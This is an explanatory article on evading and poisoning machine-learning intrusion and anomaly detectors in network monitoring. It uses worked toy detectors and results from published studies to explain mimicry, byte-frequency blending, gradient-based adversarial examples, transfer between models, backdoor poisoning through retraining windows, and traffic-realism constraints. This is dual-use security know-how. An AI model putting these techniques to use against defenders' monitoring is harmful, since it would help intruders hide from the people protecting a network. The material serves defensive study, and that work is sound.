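# Evasion and data poisoning of machine-learning anomaly and intrusion detectors in network monitoring

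## What does a learned network detector do, and where can an attacker's data reach it?

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that watches network traffic and raises alarms on suspected attacks. Many of these systems now include a detector, a model that has learned from past traffic how to score or classify new traffic. With a learned detector, engineers don't have to write a rule for every attack, and the system can catch attacks that nobody has described yet. But attackers also send traffic, so they supply some of the data the model learns from and some of the data it scores or classifies.

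In an evasion attack, an attacker changes malicious traffic so that a trained detector does not flag it. In a poisoning attack, an attacker places data in the training set so that the resulting detector errs in the attacker's favour. Both predate the current wave of deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) traces the evasion of spam filters to 2004 and poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

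### From packets to an alarm

When a student at a Czech university opens a web page, her laptop and the web server exchange packets, small blocks of data that each carry the addresses of sender and receiver. The university reaches the internet through CESNET3, a national research network with about half a million daily users. *CESNET-TimeSeries26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) describes how that network monitors its traffic. Taps in front of the edge routers copy the packets to monitoring servers. Software there groups packets that share source and destination addresses, port numbers and transport protocol into a flow, and writes a short record of the flow's start and end time, its number of packets and bytes, and its time to live, a counter that drops by one at each router. The record closes after 65 seconds without a packet, and a connection that stays busy yields a new record every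 five minutes. The record contains nothing from the page itself. Inspecting every packet is infeasible on a network of that size, and encryption hides most of the content anyway.

The next steps turn records into numbers that a model can use. *BARS* (Ahmad and Ahmed, 2026), a study of how to cut false alarms, divides the pipeline into four stages: capturing traffic, computing features (packet counts, gaps between packets, distributions of bytes), selecting the useful features, and classification. Alerts then go to analysts in a security operations centre. The feature space is the set of possible feature values, while the traffic space contains the real packets from which features are computed. The distinction matters for evasion because an attacker can change features only through the packets they send.

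Some detectors work on groups of flows instead of single flows. Koumar and colleagues combine each address's flows over ten-minute windows and record totals such as the number of bytes and of distinct destinations. The student's visit then appears only as a small increase in several totals. A common type of detector forecasts each total from its history and compares the forecast ŷ with the observed value y. The gap between them, usually divided by the typical size of such gaps, is the anomaly score, which measures how unusual an input is. The system raises an alarm if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

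In the Czech data, with a baseline that allowed for the time of year, the Christmas and summer lulls had median anomaly scores of about 0.5 to 1.2. A partial failure of the monitoring equipment in 2024 reached about 3.0, and a change to the architecture of Eduroam, the wireless service that universities share, reached about 5.6. A threshold of 2 would flag both of these events and usually raise no alert at Christmas. Neither event was an attack. An anomaly score measures only how far the data are from what was expected, so someone still has to find the cause of a high score.

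### Rules, classifiers and models of normal traffic

The oldest detectors don't learn. They use signature rules, which specify a pattern in advance, such as a byte sequence from a known exploit, and raise an alert when it appears. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) contrasts this approach with anomaly detection, which treats whatever is unusual for a user or machine as suspect. Signatures catch known attacks efficiently but miss new ones, and someone has to keep them up to date.

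Learned detectors come in two main types. A supervised classifier trains on traffic labeled benign or malicious and learns a boundary between the two. An anomaly detector learns what normal traffic looks like and flags deviations from it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

*IDSForge* (2026) compared a system that learns rules for each server's benign traffic with two supervised detectors on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used benchmark that covers five working days. Monday holds only benign traffic, and the attacks in the test set span the whole week. Trained on Monday alone, the benign-traffic system reached an F1 score of 97.55%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of the fraction of alarms that are correct and the fraction of attacks detected.) The supervised detectors, trained on all labelled flows through Tuesday, reached 78.57% and 63.29% because they had learned little about attacks that were not in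 their training set. They matched the benign-traffic system only once they were trained on data from the full week.

That comparison makes anomaly detection look somewhat better than it is. Ahmad and Ahmed point out that where labelled attacks are available, models of normal traffic typically raise more false alarms than supervised ones. IDSForge was also updated each day with flows that the benchmark had labelled benign. An operator of a live network has no such labels and has to assume that yesterday's traffic was clean.

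### What an alarm is worth

A detector's false-positive rate is the fraction of benign inputs that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the fraction of attacks that it misses. Even when both rates are low, the detector can be close to useless because benign traffic far outnumbers attacks.

Take a network with 1,000,000 flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the attacks (a false-negative rate of 10%) and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It raises 90 true alarms. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 benign flows, which makes about 1,000 false alarms. An analyst who opens an alert at random therefore finds an attack about one time in twelve. In general, if π is the fraction of flows that are malicious, d the fraction of attacks caught and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

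P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

With π = 0.0001, d = 0.9 and f = 0.001, 8.3% of alerts are real attacks. Catching every attack raises this only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.01%, raises it to 47% even with d still at 0.9.

Axelsson made this argument with a small computer installation that logged a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson admitted to guessing how many false alarms people tolerate, based on studies of power stations and paper mills, where operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, later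 collected alerts from a working security operations centre because earlier research on alert overload had relied on user studies and offered few numbers. Networks have also grown. Ahmad and Ahmed calculate that a 1% false-positive rate on ten million benign flows a day produces about 100,000 false alerts.

An operator who can't handle more false alarms has to set the detection threshold high, and any traffic that scores below it passes. Some of the attacker's room for evasion therefore comes from the variety of benign traffic rather than from anything the attacker does.

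### Why the training never ends

A detector that fits the network today will fit it less well in a few months, because users pick up new services, administrators move machines and attackers change their tools. Researchers call this drift. *FlowXpert* (2025), a traffic classifier for networks of connected devices, was trained on two hours of traffic from 1 March 2021. A week later it caught 43.65% of malicious flows and recognised 96.21% of benign ones. Its developers considered the benign figure acceptable, but by 22 March it had dropped enough that they judged retraining necessary. On the million-flow network above, a rate of 96.21% would already mean nearly 38,000 false alarms a day, so retraining was probably needed sooner than they suggest.

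Two hours is very little training data, and the Czech measurements better show how quickly a model trained on much more data loses accuracy. Koumar and colleagues trained a forecasting model once, on a full year of traffic, and ran it for the next 20 months on 40 busy series. They measured its error with SMAPE, a percentage error that runs from 0 to 200%. The median rose from 25.5% to 123.9%, while the same type of model, retrained every 30 days on the most recent year, stayed near 29.5%. After about 2.3 months, the error of the model trained once exceeded 1.5 times that of the retrained model, so they suggest retraining every two to three months. The result covers one class of forecasting model on one academic network. The Czech data cast some doubt on IDSForge's premise that benign traffic toward a server is largely known and stable. Between the first and second year, the distribution of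 daily flow counts changed significantly for 82.6% of the entities tested. A single server's traffic may well be steadier than a whole institution's, but that stability can't be relied on for years.

So operators regularly retrain the detector on recent data, called the training window. They usually do this after a drift alarm, a statistical test that compares recent traffic with a reference period. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) argue that such an alarm shows only that traffic has changed, not that a newly trained model will beat the old one. In their controlled experiments, this depended on how they built the new model and how much data they gave it. Raising its training data from 512 to 2,000 samples per class improved balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on benign and on malicious flows) by 0.38 to 1.67 points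 on all three benchmarks. In thirteen replays of real traffic in time order, always installing the new model never did worse than keeping the old one.

That is reassuring about drift but less so about attackers, because always installing the newest model also installs whatever that model learned from hostile traffic. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe each replacement as a security decision because the new model takes over all later detection. They also cite work by Kan and colleagues in which a malware detector got worse as it updated itself with its own unverified labels, even without an attacker.

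### Two points of entry

An attacker's traffic can reach the detector at two points. Evasion happens when the detector judges live traffic. If the operator stores that traffic and retrains on it, it can also poison the training data. The same flow can do both, because a flow that the detector passes as normal is a natural candidate for the next set of normal examples, and an anomaly detector has no label that would keep it out. Axelsson already listed among the drawbacks of anomaly detection that an attacker might train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal. A patient attacker can spread this training over weeks.

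Attack data also get into training sets by accident. Contamination means any attack data, accidental or deliberate, in a training set that its owner assumes is clean. The detector learns from these data in the same way whatever their origin, but the origin matters to the defender because an attacker will place poison where it does the most harm.

The design of the pipeline determines which traffic reaches the detector. At CESNET3, the software discards connections that consist of a single opening packet before it computes any totals, so they can't distort the stored series. These connections are mostly scans, which other tools catch reliably. A supervised classifier is harder to poison because the attacker must either get a wrong label onto the data or use correctly labeled data that still misleads the model, which NIST calls clean-label poisoning. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with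 evasion. The attacker poisons the training data so that the detector learns a hidden pattern, then puts that pattern in later inputs so that the detector passes them.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) classifies attacks along three axes, using terms that still appear in papers on intrusion detection. The first axis is influence. Causative attacks alter the training data, while exploratory attacks leave it alone and exploit the finished model's errors. The second is the type of harm. Integrity attacks produce false negatives, which let hostile input through, and availability attacks produce false positives, which make the system obstruct legitimate use. The third runs from targeted attacks, aimed at one particular input, to indiscriminate ones. Evasion is exploratory and usually an integrity attack. Poisoning is causative and can attack either integrity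 or availability. In one of the paper's availability examples, a merchant wants a security filter to block a competitor's customers as intruders. The equivalent against a NIDS that only raises alarms would be to overwhelm analysts with false alarms, and the arithmetic above suggests that this might take few extra ones.

NIST classifies the same attacks by learning method, by whether they happen during training or deployment, and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It keeps integrity and availability as goals and adds privacy, which covers leaks of training data or of the model itself. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a new draft of the taxonomy for public comment until 18 December. According to the announcement (NIST, 2026), the draft keeps this hierarchy and concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. The 2025 edition defines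 the attacks relevant to network detectors in detail, under what it calls predictive AI.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, including its parameters and training data. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. NIST places a range of gray-box attackers between the two, who might know the features and the type of model but not its parameters. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

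Few real intruders have white-box knowledge, but researchers study this case because it gives the worst outcome, and a defence that survives it should survive weaker attackers too. Barreno and colleagues similarly assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, and often something about the training data, because they consider it safer to overestimate an opponent.

Black-box attacks may be harder to carry out against a network detector than against an image classifier. Published attacks often assume that the attacker can query the model and read its label or score, but a NIDS usually sends its alarms to an analyst, and the sender of the traffic doesn't see them. The attacker may be able to infer something if the system also cuts connections, or if an intrusion goes undisturbed for days, but this feedback is slower and noisier than a score for every query.

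Some studies exclude attacks on the detector itself. Ahmad and Ahmed state that their adversary uses known attack patterns, has no access to the model and can't poison the training data. This scope is reasonable for a paper about false alarms, but good results under these conditions don't show whether a detector can resist evasion or poisoning.

### Five per cent of what?

An attacker's power over a learned detector depends on what the attacker knows and on how much of the data the attacker controls. Barreno and colleagues treat the attacker's share, the fraction of the data under the attacker's control, as a central limit on any attack through training data, together with the extent of that control. They remark that if the attacker controls all of the data, it is hard to see how a model could learn anything useful. When the attacker controls only part of the data, a percentage means little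 unless the reader knows what it is a percentage of.

An attacker who controls 5% of a training window of one million flows can choose the features of 50,000 flows, within the limits of what real traffic can produce. The other 950,000 are unchanged, and a defender can hope to find the flows that look out of place and remove them.

If a detector learns from ten-minute traffic totals, an attacker who adds 5% to the volume on one link around the clock shifts every training point a little. No clean points remain for comparison, and no single point looks very strange. But the attacker can only add to the totals and does not fully control any of them.

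An attacker may instead control 5% of the clients in federated learning, where several organisations train a shared model by sending model updates to a server while keeping their traffic local. This attacker can send false updates without producing any traffic. How far these updates move the shared model depends on how the server combines what it receives. An attacker who controls 5% of the labels changes the labels but leaves the traffic untouched.

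These shares don't convert into one another in any simple way, and in the Czech network they can be far apart. Six of its 285 institutions carry half of all the traffic. If each institution were a client in a shared training scheme, each of those six would make up about 0.35% of the clients and, on average, 8% of the volume. The gap was wider in one small subnet that Koumar and colleagues followed for four and a half years. Between April and July 2023 its flow count rose about tenfold, and one of the 135 addresses in the data produced 99.5% of the excess, or roughly nine-tenths of all flows in that period. They trace this to a real, short-lived machine rather than a measurement fault.

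The share of training data an attacker can poison also depends on the length of the training window. Thirty days of an attacker's traffic span all of a 30-day window but only about 8% of a one-year window. The longer window dilutes the poisoned data but also retains it for longer, so a model retrained monthly on the past year would learn from the same poisoned month about twelve times.

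## Why can malicious traffic pass a detector that was trained well?

An attacker who controls none of the training data can still get traffic past a detector that was trained on clean, correctly labeled data and makes few errors on held-out traffic. No feature of a flow records whether its sender means harm, so the detector relies on features such as packet counts, durations and timings that were associated with attacks or ordinary use in the training data. An attacker can therefore change the detector's score by changing these features, as long as the attack still works and does the same harm.

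### An invented detector with two features

Suppose a detector looks for data theft and receives two numbers about each machine: *a*, the megabytes it sends out per minute, and *b*, the connections it opens per minute. From past thefts and past normal use it has learned the score

g = 2a + b − 12

and it raises an alarm when g is above zero. On a chart with *a* on one axis and *b* on the other, the points where g equals zero form a straight line, the decision boundary. An office machine with a = 1 and b = 4 scores −6. An intruder who copies a 100-megabyte database at 5 megabytes a minute, with six connections a minute, scores 4 and sets off the alarm. At 2 megabytes a minute the same intruder scores −2, and the point has crossed the line. The theft takes 50 minutes instead of 20, and the intruder ends up with the same database.

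This detector was trained correctly. The thefts in its training data were fast, and the line correctly separates fast thefts from normal use. A low error rate on test data shows only that a detector handles attacks like those already collected, from people who mostly weren't trying to avoid it.

The intruder can slow the copying down but can't stop it, because stealing data requires sending it out. A flood meant to overwhelm a server also has to be large. Changing a feature that serves the attack's purpose hinders the attack, so a detector that relies on such features should be harder to evade. The altered traffic must also remain valid, which rules out many points that look reachable on the chart.

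### When the monitor misreads the packets

The problem is older than learned detectors. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out that a signature system receives copies of packets and has to predict what the receiving machine will do with the originals. The prediction can fail for ordinary reasons. Most operating systems reject a packet with a bad checksum (a number used to detect damage in transit), but some older ones might accept it. A machine that has run out of memory discards packets that the monitor treats as processed.

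An attacker can exploit differences between the monitor and the target in two ways. In what Ptacek and Newsham called insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects, so the monitor reads extra material in the message and the signature no longer matches. They used evasion only for inconsistencies that let packets slip past the monitor, though both count as evasion in today's broader sense. The attacker has to know how the monitor and the target treat odd packets differently. Most commercial products had secret designs at the time, but Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular and found every one vulnerable to each of their attacks.

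The systems applied their signatures to a faulty reconstruction of the traffic, so better signatures would not have helped. A learned detector has the same problem if it computes its features from the same captured packets.

### Imitating normal behaviour

Anomaly detection seemed like an answer to attackers who keep varying their attacks, since every variant should still look unusual. Wagner and Soto (2002) tested this idea in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, using a detector that monitors a single computer instead of a network. It watches system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. During training, it stores the runs of six consecutive calls that occur in normal use. Afterwards, it counts the runs in new activity that are missing from its store.

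Wagner and Soto assumed an attacker who knows the algorithm, can predict most of the stored runs of system calls by looking at similar machines, and can take over a program without being detected. The detector stores the order of the calls but ignores their arguments, so opening a harmless library file looks the same as opening the password file. It also accepts any sequence made up of familiar runs, even one that the real program could never produce. The attacker can therefore hide harmful calls in a sequence that resembles normal operation, which Wagner and Soto named a mimicry attack.

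How well mimicry works depends on how precisely the detector's database describes normal behaviour. The researchers could not get the existing attack they chose past the detector in its original form, however much harmless activity they added, because three of its system calls always produced an unfamiliar sequence. They had to settle for a different harmful result that needed only familiar sequences. A more precise database might have blocked that too, and they advise designers to keep it as small and exact as possible. They admit that their evidence is thin. They used one attack on one program and confirmed on a related detector that the disguised sequence would raise no alarm, but never ran it as a live attack, so their work shows that mimicry is possible but not how often it would succeed.

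In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, by Fogla, Sharif and colleagues, applied the idea to network traffic. Attackers already used polymorphism, which gives every copy of an attack different bytes so that no signature fits them all. But the copies still didn't look like normal traffic, so an anomaly detector called PAYL could catch them. PAYL learns how often each byte value occurs in normal packets of a given length sent to a given port. Normal web traffic consists mostly of printable characters, unlike attack code. Fogla and colleagues altered the attack packets until their byte frequencies were close to normal, which they called blending.

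In the blending attack that Fogla and colleagues describe, the attacker knows which learning algorithm the detector uses and can watch normal traffic to the target, which is enough to build an approximate copy of the detector's profile. The attacker doesn't know the exact threshold, only roughly how many false alarms an operator will tolerate. The attack works because byte frequencies don't show what the bytes do when the target reads them, so a harmful packet and a harmless one can have the same frequencies. They concede that other detectors, which look for executable code in the traffic, might still catch a blended attack.

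Encryption now hides most of the content that PAYL relied on. But the same reasoning applies to flow records, since a duration and a byte count describe a connection in even less detail than byte frequencies do.

### Following the gradient

Mimicry requires knowing what normal traffic looks like. An attacker who can examine the model has a more direct guide, the gradient of its score, which is how fast the score changes with each feature. For the invented detector it is (2, 1), because sending one megabyte less per minute lowers the score by 2 and opening one connection fewer lowers it by 1. The shortest path from the intruder's point (5, 6) to the boundary runs against the gradient and ends at (3.4, 5.2), so *a* changes by twice as much as *b*. An attacker could read this path off a chart of two features. Hundreds of features can't be charted this way, but a computer can still calculate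 the gradient of a neural network's score.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, used gradients to study detectors of malicious PDF files. They treat evasion as an optimisation problem:

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max.

Here x₀ is the original attack, x the altered version, d the distance between them, and d_max the largest distance the attacker can allow. The attacker seeks the lowest score within that limit, because a defender could catch an attack scoring just below zero by moving the threshold slightly. A white-box attacker uses the real detector's gradient. A gray-box attacker, who knows only the features and the type of classifier, trains a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data.

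Gradients can also lead the attacker into regions with no training data. The score means little there because training did not constrain it, and a surrogate may well disagree with the real detector. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that favours points near known legitimate samples, and compared its effect to mimicry attacks on network detectors.

The term "adversarial examples" and most of the later methods came from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used the term for images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a network misclassify an image it had recognised correctly. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, tailored changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every image. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits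 hardly readable, yet about half were still classified correctly. The networks were fragile only to changes in particular directions, which random noise almost never follows but an attacker with access to the model can compute.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers also have this weakness, which many people had thought was particular to deep networks. The paper attributes it to the accumulation of many small changes. If a linear score has n features with weights of average size w, shifting every feature by a small amount ε in the unfavourable direction moves the score by ε × n × w. With ε = 0.01 and w = 1, the score moves by 0.02 with two features and by 10 with a thousand, because all the small changes push it the same way.

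An adversarial image has to look unchanged to a person, which keeps the changes small. Nobody looks at network flows that way, so an attacker can change a flow's features a great deal as long as the attack still works. However, these features depend on one another, so the attacker can't set each one separately, as they could with the pixels of an image.

### Why an example made against one model can fool another

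Few intruders have the white-box access that image researchers usually assumed. These methods still matter to network defenders mainly because adversarial examples can transfer, so an input made to fool one model can also fool another that the attacker has never examined.

Szegedy and colleagues measured how often adversarial examples made against one handwritten-digit classifier also fool another. Of the examples made against a network with two layers of 200 units, 20.3% also fooled a smaller network, while stronger random noise never did. Only 6.6% of the examples made against the smaller network fooled the larger one. The researchers also reported transfer between networks trained on separate halves of the data, so the errors were not quirks of a single training run.

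Evasive inputs can transfer between models partly because models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar boundaries. Suppose a second company trains its own theft detector on different thefts and arrives at 1.8a + 1.1b − 11.5. The slow theft at (2, 6) scores −1.3 and passes this detector too. The point (3.4, 5.2), which sat exactly on the first boundary, scores 0.34 and raises an alarm. Inputs that pass a surrogate by a wide margin are the most likely to transfer.

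It is harder to explain why networks share the sensitivities that Szegedy and colleagues found. One early suggestion was that the harmful changes align with the models' weights. According to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), this idea came from experiments on small images, and later work found that it did not hold for models trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

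Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap (superposition), and a change aimed at one concept also affects others. How they overlap depends partly on which inputs occur together in the training data. In small artificial networks trained on uncorrelated inputs, each training run produced its own arrangement, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. With strongly correlated inputs, the runs converged on nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred. When a network had enough dimensions to keep the concepts apart, a thousand attempts produced no adversarial example. Stevinson and colleagues found similar patterns in image classifiers, but they claim only that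 overlap is sufficient for this vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) treats overlap as a serious candidate for the main cause, but acknowledges that no explanation is widely accepted.

The theory is about neural networks, but many network detectors are other kinds of model. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, generated examples against one neural network, the surrogate, and tested them on fifteen detectors of various types. Three of the eight methods reached median success rates of 82 to 88%, and the rest did less well. The methods changed feature values, not real packets. On test data that mixed ordinary attacks with altered ones, the detection rate of a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) fell from 97% to 65%, while that of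 a second neural network fell only from 91% to 80%. So a detector's similarity to the surrogate was a poor guide to whether it would share the surrogate's weakness.

The earlier *Demystifying the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Networks* (2021) came to nearly the opposite conclusion, reporting that adversarial samples often don't transfer in this field. In one comparison between two neural networks with the same design but different training data, attacks that succeeded 98 to 100% of the time on the first succeeded at most 11% of the time on the second. The studies may differ because shared data matter more than shared design, since all of Alatawi's detectors learned from the same traffic records with the same features, but this is only a guess from two studies. If it is right, a product trained once and sold to many customers is more exposed than a detector trained on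 one organisation's own traffic. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) concludes that hiding a model's parameters does not necessarily protect it, which seems consistent with these mixed results.

### What an anomaly detector leaves open

Biggio and colleagues drew two kinds of boundary that help to distinguish a classifier from an anomaly detector. A classifier may learn a closed boundary around the malicious samples. Everything outside it then passes, including traffic that resembles nothing in the training data, so an attack can leave the enclosed region in any direction. An anomaly detector's boundary surrounds normal traffic, which makes it harder to evade in this respect because the attacker has to end up inside that one region. A bizarre flow that such a classifier ignores will set off an anomaly detector.

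An attacker can use mimicry or blending to make malicious traffic resemble normal traffic without knowing the detector's gradient. The attacker needs only a fair idea of what normal traffic looks like, and an intruder who already controls one machine on the network can often learn this by watching traffic.

The more ordinary traffic varies, the wider the range a detector has to accept as normal. For example, a forecasting detector might raise an alarm when traffic differs from the forecast by more than twice the typical gap between the two. If it expects a server to send 100 megabytes an hour and the typical gap is 10, a thief can add 20 megabytes without an alarm in an hour when legitimate traffic matches the forecast. If the server is less regular and the typical gap is 40, the thief can add 80. The detector is working as designed in both cases, since a tighter limit would flag legitimate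 users.

Fogla and colleagues measured the same effect in PAYL. For packets of 1,460 bytes, reducing the share of normal packets flagged from 10% to 0.01% required raising the threshold from 74.5 to 243.4, so an attack packet could deviate more than three times as far from the profile without being flagged. A version of PAYL that counted pairs of bytes gave attack packets higher scores at every length, but it also needed much higher thresholds to limit false alarms, so it was only marginally better at catching attacks.

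They also proved that it is NP-complete to find a way of swapping each byte value in an attack for another so that every pair of bytes in the result occurs in normal traffic. This means that no known method of finding such a swap stays fast as the problem grows. The attacks still got through because the detector accepted any traffic that scored below its threshold, even if the match wasn't perfect.

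Lowering the detection threshold makes evasion harder but causes more false alarms. Even with PAYL set to flag 10% of normal packets, blended attacks passed in most of the configurations that Fogla and colleagues tried.

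## How much evasion remains when the traffic must still work?

An attacker who knows which feature values a detector would accept still has to send packets that produce them. Many published attacks skip this step. Researchers alter the feature values of a malicious flow until the detector classifies it as benign, and count that as a success. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) points out that such work often assumes that feasible traffic exists for the altered values, though it may not.

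Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, worked out what this step involves for any detector that judges real objects by their features. What they call the problem space, the set of real objects, is the traffic space of a NIDS. Feature extraction is a function φ that turns packets z into a row of features x = φ(z). An attacker can't run φ backwards, because many different sets of packets share the same totals and averages, and some rows of features match no packets at all. So the attacker has to transform the packets themselves, and the detector then receives

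φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η,

where T is the transformation, δ the change in features that the attacker wanted, and η the side effects, the further changes that come along because the traffic has to stay real. Side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help the attacker or undo the evasion.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint on how an attacker can change an object to evade detection. The attacker can use only changes they are able to make. For example, the sender of a packet can delay it but can't rewrite the server's reply. The changes must preserve what the object does, which here means that the attack still works. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing, such as software that discards malformed packets before computing features.

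Pierazzi and colleagues also proved that a traffic-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the same constraints. The reverse is guaranteed only if the attacker can set every feature to any permitted value, as with the pixels of an image. If a thorough feature-space search finds no attack, that suggests real traffic can't evade the detector either, provided that the researchers haven't excluded feature values that real traffic could reach. Evasion can still succeed under constraints. In experiments on Android malware rather than traffic, Pierazzi and colleagues automatically generated thousands of realistic malicious apps, at a few minutes each, that evaded both a leading classifier and a hardened version of it.

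### A flow record that no traffic could produce

Suppose an intruder uploads 120,000 bytes of stolen files in 10 seconds, using 100 packets. The flow record shows a mean packet size of 1,200 bytes and a rate of 10 packets a second. An invented detector looks only at the mean size m and the rate r. Its score is

g = m/100 + r − 16,

and it raises an alarm above zero. The upload scores 6. A feature-space attack lowers m to 900 and r to 6, which gives −1, and counts as a success. But the record still shows 120,000 bytes in 10 seconds. Six packets a second for 10 seconds make 60 packets, and 60 packets of 900 bytes carry only 54,000 bytes. No traffic could produce this record.

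If the intruder actually cuts the packets to 900 bytes, the same files need 134 of them. Sent within 10 seconds, that is 13.4 packets a second, and the score rises to 6.4, slightly worse than before. The intruder can still evade the detector by spreading the packets over 22 seconds, which brings the score to −1, but this takes longer and might fail against a detector that also looked at duration. The server's half of the record changes too, because a receiving machine commonly acknowledges about every second packet, so it would send about 67 acknowledgements instead of 50.

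Real detectors use many features linked like this. *NetDiffuser* (2026) gives the example of the mean, standard deviation and maximum of the gaps between packets, all calculated from the same gaps. *Toward Realistic Adversarial Attacks in IDS* (2025) separates syntactic constraints, which keep each value within a possible range, from semantic constraints, which keep linked values consistent. In the invented record, 900 bytes and 6 packets a second are each possible on their own, so only a semantic check would catch the problem.

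*Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (Grini, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) measured how often standard attack methods break such rules. The researchers ran seven methods against a neural network trained on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark of connection records, and discarded every altered record that was impossible, such as one that belonged to two protocols at once or combined TCP with a service that runs over UDP. The worst method produced 80.3% invalid records. Removing the invalid records reduced the severity of most of the attacks by between 52% and almost 100%. Methods that shift every feature a little were poorly suited to network data, while one that changes only a few features fared better. Against one type of neural network, four of the methods produced no valid records.

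Studies that ignore the rules working traffic must follow can greatly overstate evasion. The evasion that remains after filtering out invalid records is weaker evidence about a careful attacker, because the attack methods ignored the rules and the remaining records obeyed them only by chance. An attacker who follows the rules from the start should evade detection more often than those methods did after filtering.

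### Altered records that obey the rules

Alatawi's transfer tests are a good baseline because they changed feature values in flow records from several networks without imposing any traffic rules. On average, the detectors caught 87% of attacks in the original test data, but only 67% once the altered attacks were added. The 67% covers 230,879 ordinary attacks and 205,224 altered ones. If the detectors still caught 87% of the ordinary attacks, they caught only about 44% of the altered ones, so about 56% passed. The paper's results also give 56% as the average success rate, although its abstract says 41%.

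Alatawi also tested defences. Letting several ordinary detectors vote hardly helped, and between 52% and 60% of altered attacks still passed. Adding altered attacks to the training data cut the average share that passed to 25%. An ensemble of decision trees trained the same way cut it to 3%, although 27% of the examples from one method still got through. But the training examples came from the same eight methods and the same surrogate as the test examples, so these results show only how well the defence handles the kinds of attack it was trained on.

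*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (Debicha, Kenaza and colleagues, 2026) restricts how an attack on a network of Internet-of-Things devices can change its traffic. The detectors use thirteen features of each flow. The attacker directly controls three: the flow's duration and the number of packets and bytes it sends. Five more, such as the total number of packets and the packet rate, depend on these, and the method adjusts them to match. The other five stay fixed: the server's packets and bytes, the protocol and the two port numbers.

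Debicha and colleagues tested four common types of classifier against an outside attacker who never queries the real detector and instead trains a substitute on similar data. All four scored above 90% on unaltered traffic from two laboratory datasets, Bot-IoT and ToN-IoT. For XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the last, detection of distributed floods (attacks that overwhelm a server from many machines) fell from 100% to 14% on Bot-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT. Detection of backdoor traffic fell from over 90% to under 10% for all four classifiers. Averaged over the attacker's substitutes, the four detectors caught between 49% and 64% of altered attacks.

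Much evasion therefore remained possible under the rules, but two of the study's assumptions favour the attacker. The substitute model was trained on one half of each dataset and the real detector on the other, so both halves came from the same laboratory network. A real outsider would have to imitate the network using only public information. The researchers also altered flow records and did not report replaying any packets. The numbers in an altered flood's records may be consistent, but nobody checked whether the flood would still overwhelm its target.

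Their defence puts a filter in front of the detector. Thirteen small models each check one feature for signs of alteration, and the filter uses a weighted combination of their outputs to decide whether to stop the flow. The average detection rate rose to between 60% and 74%, depending on the detector and on how the filter combined the outputs. However, one version of the filter lowered a decision tree's detection rate from 50% to 39% on examples made with a random forest. Detection rates also don't show how many benign flows the filter would stop.

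*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) allowed similar kinds of change and reached almost the opposite result. The study used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 with 82 features per flow. The attacker could alter the 42 that depend on the sender, which describe the timing, number and size of packets, but not the server's replies or the protocol fields. After each change, Zaro rounded counts to whole numbers and put the minimum, mean and maximum back in order where necessary. Zaro also limited the size of each change, so a typical feature could at most roughly double. Zaro set the threshold so that detectors flagged 1% of benign flows.

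Before the attack, the four detectors (a random forest, XGBoost and two neural networks) caught at least 99.9% of known attacks. Under the strongest attack within the limit, they still caught between 90.9% and 99.7%. Zaro tested a strong attacker, who had full knowledge of the neural networks and could repeatedly query the scores of the tree-based detectors, and confirmed the tree results with an exact search for evasive inputs. When Zaro trained the detectors on earlier traffic and tested them on later traffic, worst-case detection by the weakest detector, a convolutional neural network, fell from 90.9% to 80.3%, while the tree-based detectors stayed above 98%.

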